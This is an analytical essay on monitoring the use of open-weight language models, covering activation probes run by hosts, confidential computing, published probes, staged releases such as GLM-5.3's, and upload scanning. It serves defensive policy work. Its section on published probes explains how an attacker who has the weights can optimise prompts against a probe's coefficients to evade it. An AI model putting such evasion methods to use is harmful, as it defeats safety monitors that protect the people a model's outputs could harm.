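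In September 2026, Goodfire entered a partnership with Hugging Face and Base Labs, the research arm of the host Baseten. Goodfire's monitors went on sale through Baseten the next month. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* gives hosts a commercial reason to care about safety, since many organisations distrust open models and so hesitate to deploy them. Base Labs plans to build a "safety stack" for these models. Much of the planned work would change the models themselves, for example by dealing with hidden trigger words or censorship, so monitoring them in use would be an addition to that work.

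Base Labs also says that Baseten sees the full range of tasks people use language models for, and wants to build benchmarks from this. Baseten's traffic would be ideal for setting a probe's threshold. Universities and developers that only release a model's weights don't have this traffic.

Customers may not want their host to look at their prompts, however. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI hosts and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards OpenRouter, which resells many hosts' services, disconnected three hosts. Some hosts now compete on being unable to read prompts. They run the model in a protected machine, where special hardware allows only the code inside to see the text. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the exact code that is running,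 which customers can check before sending anything.

This technology could make monitoring more acceptable, because the probe could run inside the protected machine. The host would publish the probe's code with the rest of its code, and customers could confirm that only a score left the machine. Miller adds that public logs can preserve the certificates, so an auditor could later check whether the host was running the probe on a particular day. If the probe flags a conversation, a second automated monitor could read it inside the machine, but a human reviewer couldn't without breaking the promise to the customer. The host would have to act on the automated result or ask the customer to share the text. Asking is fairer because probes produce many false alarms, but it won't work if the customer is the attacker.

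Customers who dislike being monitored can also move to a host that doesn't do it. This is a small problem with honest businesses, since they are the ones asking for reassurance, but someone planning a crime has every reason to move. Through a reseller, this may take only a change of settings. But resellers can also put pressure on hosts. OpenRouter cut off three hosts over leaks, and it could require hosts to run a working monitor if they want to sell through it. A developer could try something similar with its licence. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review before an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion can offer the model as a service. That covers the largest cloud companies but probably few specialist hosts, and a review before launch isn't monitoring. It is still a precedent for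 a licence that sets a safety condition specifically for hosts.

Hosts also can't see the copies that people run privately. Unsloth AI's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* offers compressed versions of the model for local use, but few people have a computer that can run them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors for this reason. Hosts therefore probably handle a larger share of use for the most capable models, where monitoring matters most, than for small ones. That advantage will shrink as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

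### Probes published with the weights

UK AISI includes tools that monitor a model's "internal cognition" among the safeguards a developer can release with its weights. To be useful to someone outside the developer, a probe would need to come with its labelled training examples and test results, including false-positive rates. Tse and colleagues want model cards to state what kind of safety monitoring applies, whether it covers the full reasoning or just the final output, and what risk remains. Model cards would also be a natural place for a probe's test results.

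No major developer appears to have published a full package of this kind. Google DeepMind came close with Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites it as a release that could greatly benefit safety research. The autoencoders help researchers find features in the activations, but a bank would still have to build and test a detector from those features. Meta's Llama Guard is ready to use, but it checks a model's inputs and outputs, not its activations.

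OpenAI has released open-weight safety models too. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* welcomes them but notes that OpenAI did not publish the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. Leaving out the examples would be a serious problem for a probe, because anyone who fine-tunes the model needs them to check the probe and train a new one. McKenzie and colleagues published their code and dataset for a probe on Llama, so outside researchers have published more of this material than the model's developer has.

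A published probe should still work on the many derivatives that are only compressed copies of the original model, so the inaccuracy that fine-tuning can cause is a weak reason not to publish one.

A harder problem is that attackers can study a published probe. With the weights and the probe's coefficients, they can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the score. They can make thousands of attempts on their own machines without anyone noticing, then send the finished prompt to a host that uses the same probe.

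A host can defend itself by training its own version of the published probe. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the published probe has weights w = (1, 0) and flags scores above 1. A harmful request produces (2, 1), which scores 2 and is flagged. The attacker rewords it until it produces (0.5, 1), which scores 0.5 and gets through. If the host has added its own training examples and its probe has w = (0.6, 0.8), the reworded request scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and is still flagged. In practice the two probes might be much more alike, and then the same rewording could evade both.

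Keeping the probe secret would offer less protection than it seems to, because anyone who has the weights can collect harmful and harmless requests, train a similar probe and practise evading it. An attacker can't do this with a closed model, because he has no activations to train on. The developer of an open-weight model therefore gives up relatively little by publishing its probe, and honest operators gain a lot. Hosts should treat the published version as a starting point and keep some of their own training examples private.

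### Delayed and staged release

A developer can also do the monitoring itself for longer by delaying the release of the model's weights. The American company Thinking Machines Lab adopted this as policy in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in steps and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. The decision depends partly on the model and partly on whether defenders are ready for it. The company acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who could misuse them.

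Z.ai did something similar in August with GLM-5.3, which had turned out to be better at hacking than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version, according to figures from Z.ai's model card that KIberblick reproduces. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on 28 August.

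Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, say that vetted security partners got access to the model before it was released more broadly. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model on 14 August, so some of the security testing probably overlapped with ordinary use.

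The stages differ in how much a developer can monitor:

| Stage | Who proposed or used it | What the developer can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted partners or defenders | Both companies | Everything, if the model stays on the developer's machines |
| Paid access through the developer's service | Both companies | Activations and accounts, with the power to suspend users |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Thinking Machines Lab | The customer's training examples and the altered model's activations |
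| Published weights | Both companies | Only use of its own service, and derivatives that people make public |

Hosted fine-tuning deserves more attention because it could let the developer test its probes on hundreds of real modifications before release and find out which kinds make the probes fail. The developer could then publish probes it knows are fairly robust, with a warning about the kinds of modification that break them.

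Neither company has shown that it used the stages this way. Tse and colleagues mention safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 but not monitoring of its activations. Thinking Machines Lab decided to release its own model, Inkling, on the basis of tests. It ran internal evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Those tests are worth doing, but they don't show what ordinary customers would do with the model.

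Two weeks is also a short time to observe rare problems. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a day, and a dangerous failure occurs once in a million sessions. Over 14 days, the service would handle 1.4 million sessions, and the chance of seeing no failures would be about 25% (e^−1.4). If the failure occurred once in ten million sessions, the chance of missing it would be 87%. These figures assume the monitor catches every failure.

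Someone who plans to misuse the model can wait for the weights, and then the developer can no longer monitor what they do with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A delay by one company also achieves less if attackers can use another company's model. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 for first place among open models on a general capability index when Z.ai released it, 凤凰网 reported.

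Delaying a release gives defenders a head start and keeps open the option of not publishing at all. SiliconANGLE reports that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, about half of them of medium severity or worse. Software maintainers can begin to fix these flaws before everyone has a tool that finds them, though many would need longer than two weeks. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release if the model crossed a "red line" for unacceptable risk. A developer can do that only before it publishes the weights. This is the strongest reason to stage a release, even if most users of concern do nothing suspicious until the delay ends.

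### Checks on uploads

After release, most people download a model's weights from a few websites. Tse and colleagues call these distribution platforms the natural point for ecosystem-wide access controls, and name the platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining places to monitor use. Google has proposed that platforms scan models for missing safeguards on upload.

Hugging Face is the most important of these sites. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that it holds 3 million open models, that more than 200,000 companies rely on it, and that Nvidia is buying it for $12.9 billion. Nvidia promises to keep the platform open and let users choose freely among models, cloud services and hardware. That promise doesn't rule out safety checks, but Nvidia sells the chips that people run these models on, so it has a commercial reason not to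 make the models harder to use.

Computing time isn't much of an obstacle to scanning. Google's scanner takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, so scanning 3 million models would take about one to four years on a single machine, or four days to two weeks on a hundred. Very large models would take longer, and the scanner works only on language models, but a platform could start with the most downloaded ones.

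Accuracy is a bigger problem, since Google's scanner failed to flag some models with their safeguards removed. A platform that deleted every model with a bad score would also delete harmless research models, and people would upload the rest elsewhere. Labeling models instead would do less harm when the scanner was wrong. A company choosing a model for its customers would probably avoid one marked "safeguards may be missing", but the label could also help someone find an uncensored model.

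An upload check can't detect misuse, but platforms could help with monitoring more directly by listing probes on each model's page, with test results for that exact version. Users would then know before installing a derivative if it had no tested probe. Hugging Face is better placed than anyone to try this because it has the model pages and a partnership with a company that makes probes.

### Openness as a form of oversight

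François and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many organisations develop their own protections, and bringing more cultures into oversight. Their paper reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Several of the authors work for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, so their support for openness is to be expected. They also acknowledge gaps, including a shortage of tests in languages other than English and limited defences for agents against planted instructions.

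A company that runs an open model controls its safety tools, including probes, and decides when the model changes. A closed provider can update its model unexpectedly, and safety tools that a customer tuned to the old version may work less well on the new one.

François and colleagues also draw a comparison with security software. They quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security experts that open tools help defenders more than attackers, since many attackers will get the tools anyway. For AI models, the comparison depends on whether attackers would get equally capable models anyway. If five such models are already public, a sixth adds little for attackers but gives researchers something new to study. But the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability gives attackers something they could not have downloaded before.

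Outside researchers can inspect a model to find flaws and build tools, but inspection doesn't show them how other people use it. Tse and colleagues caution that the benefits of inspection depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

The tools are also hard to use together. François and colleagues describe a young field in which projects duplicate each other's work and often don't interoperate. Closed models usually come with some safety features built in, whereas a company that runs an open model has to assemble its own. They add that where regulation is unsettled, companies often invest in safety because they are concerned about their reputation. Someone running a private copy anonymously doesn't have that incentive.

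### Four cases

Hosts are best placed to monitor other people's use of open models, because they have the access, the customer records and the power to intervene. A company that runs its own copy is similarly placed to monitor its own agents. Both would monitor better with probes and examples from the developer, which knows the model best but can't see most of its use.

| Case | Who can read the activations? | Who has a reason to? | Which proposal would reach it? |
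|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, to protect its reputation and learn about failures before release | Staged release, which keeps all use here for longer |
| A third-party host | The host | The host, if customers pay for monitoring or it fears liability, and customers who worry about their own agents | Monitoring by hosts, with published probes to reduce the work |
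| A company running its own copy | The company | The company, if a mistake by its agent would be costly | Published probes, upload checks before it chooses a model, and tools from outside researchers |
| An individual with an altered copy | Only the individual | Possible victims, the police and perhaps the developer, none of whom has access | Delaying or withholding the weights. Upload checks might make altered copies harder to find, but no proposal monitors their use |
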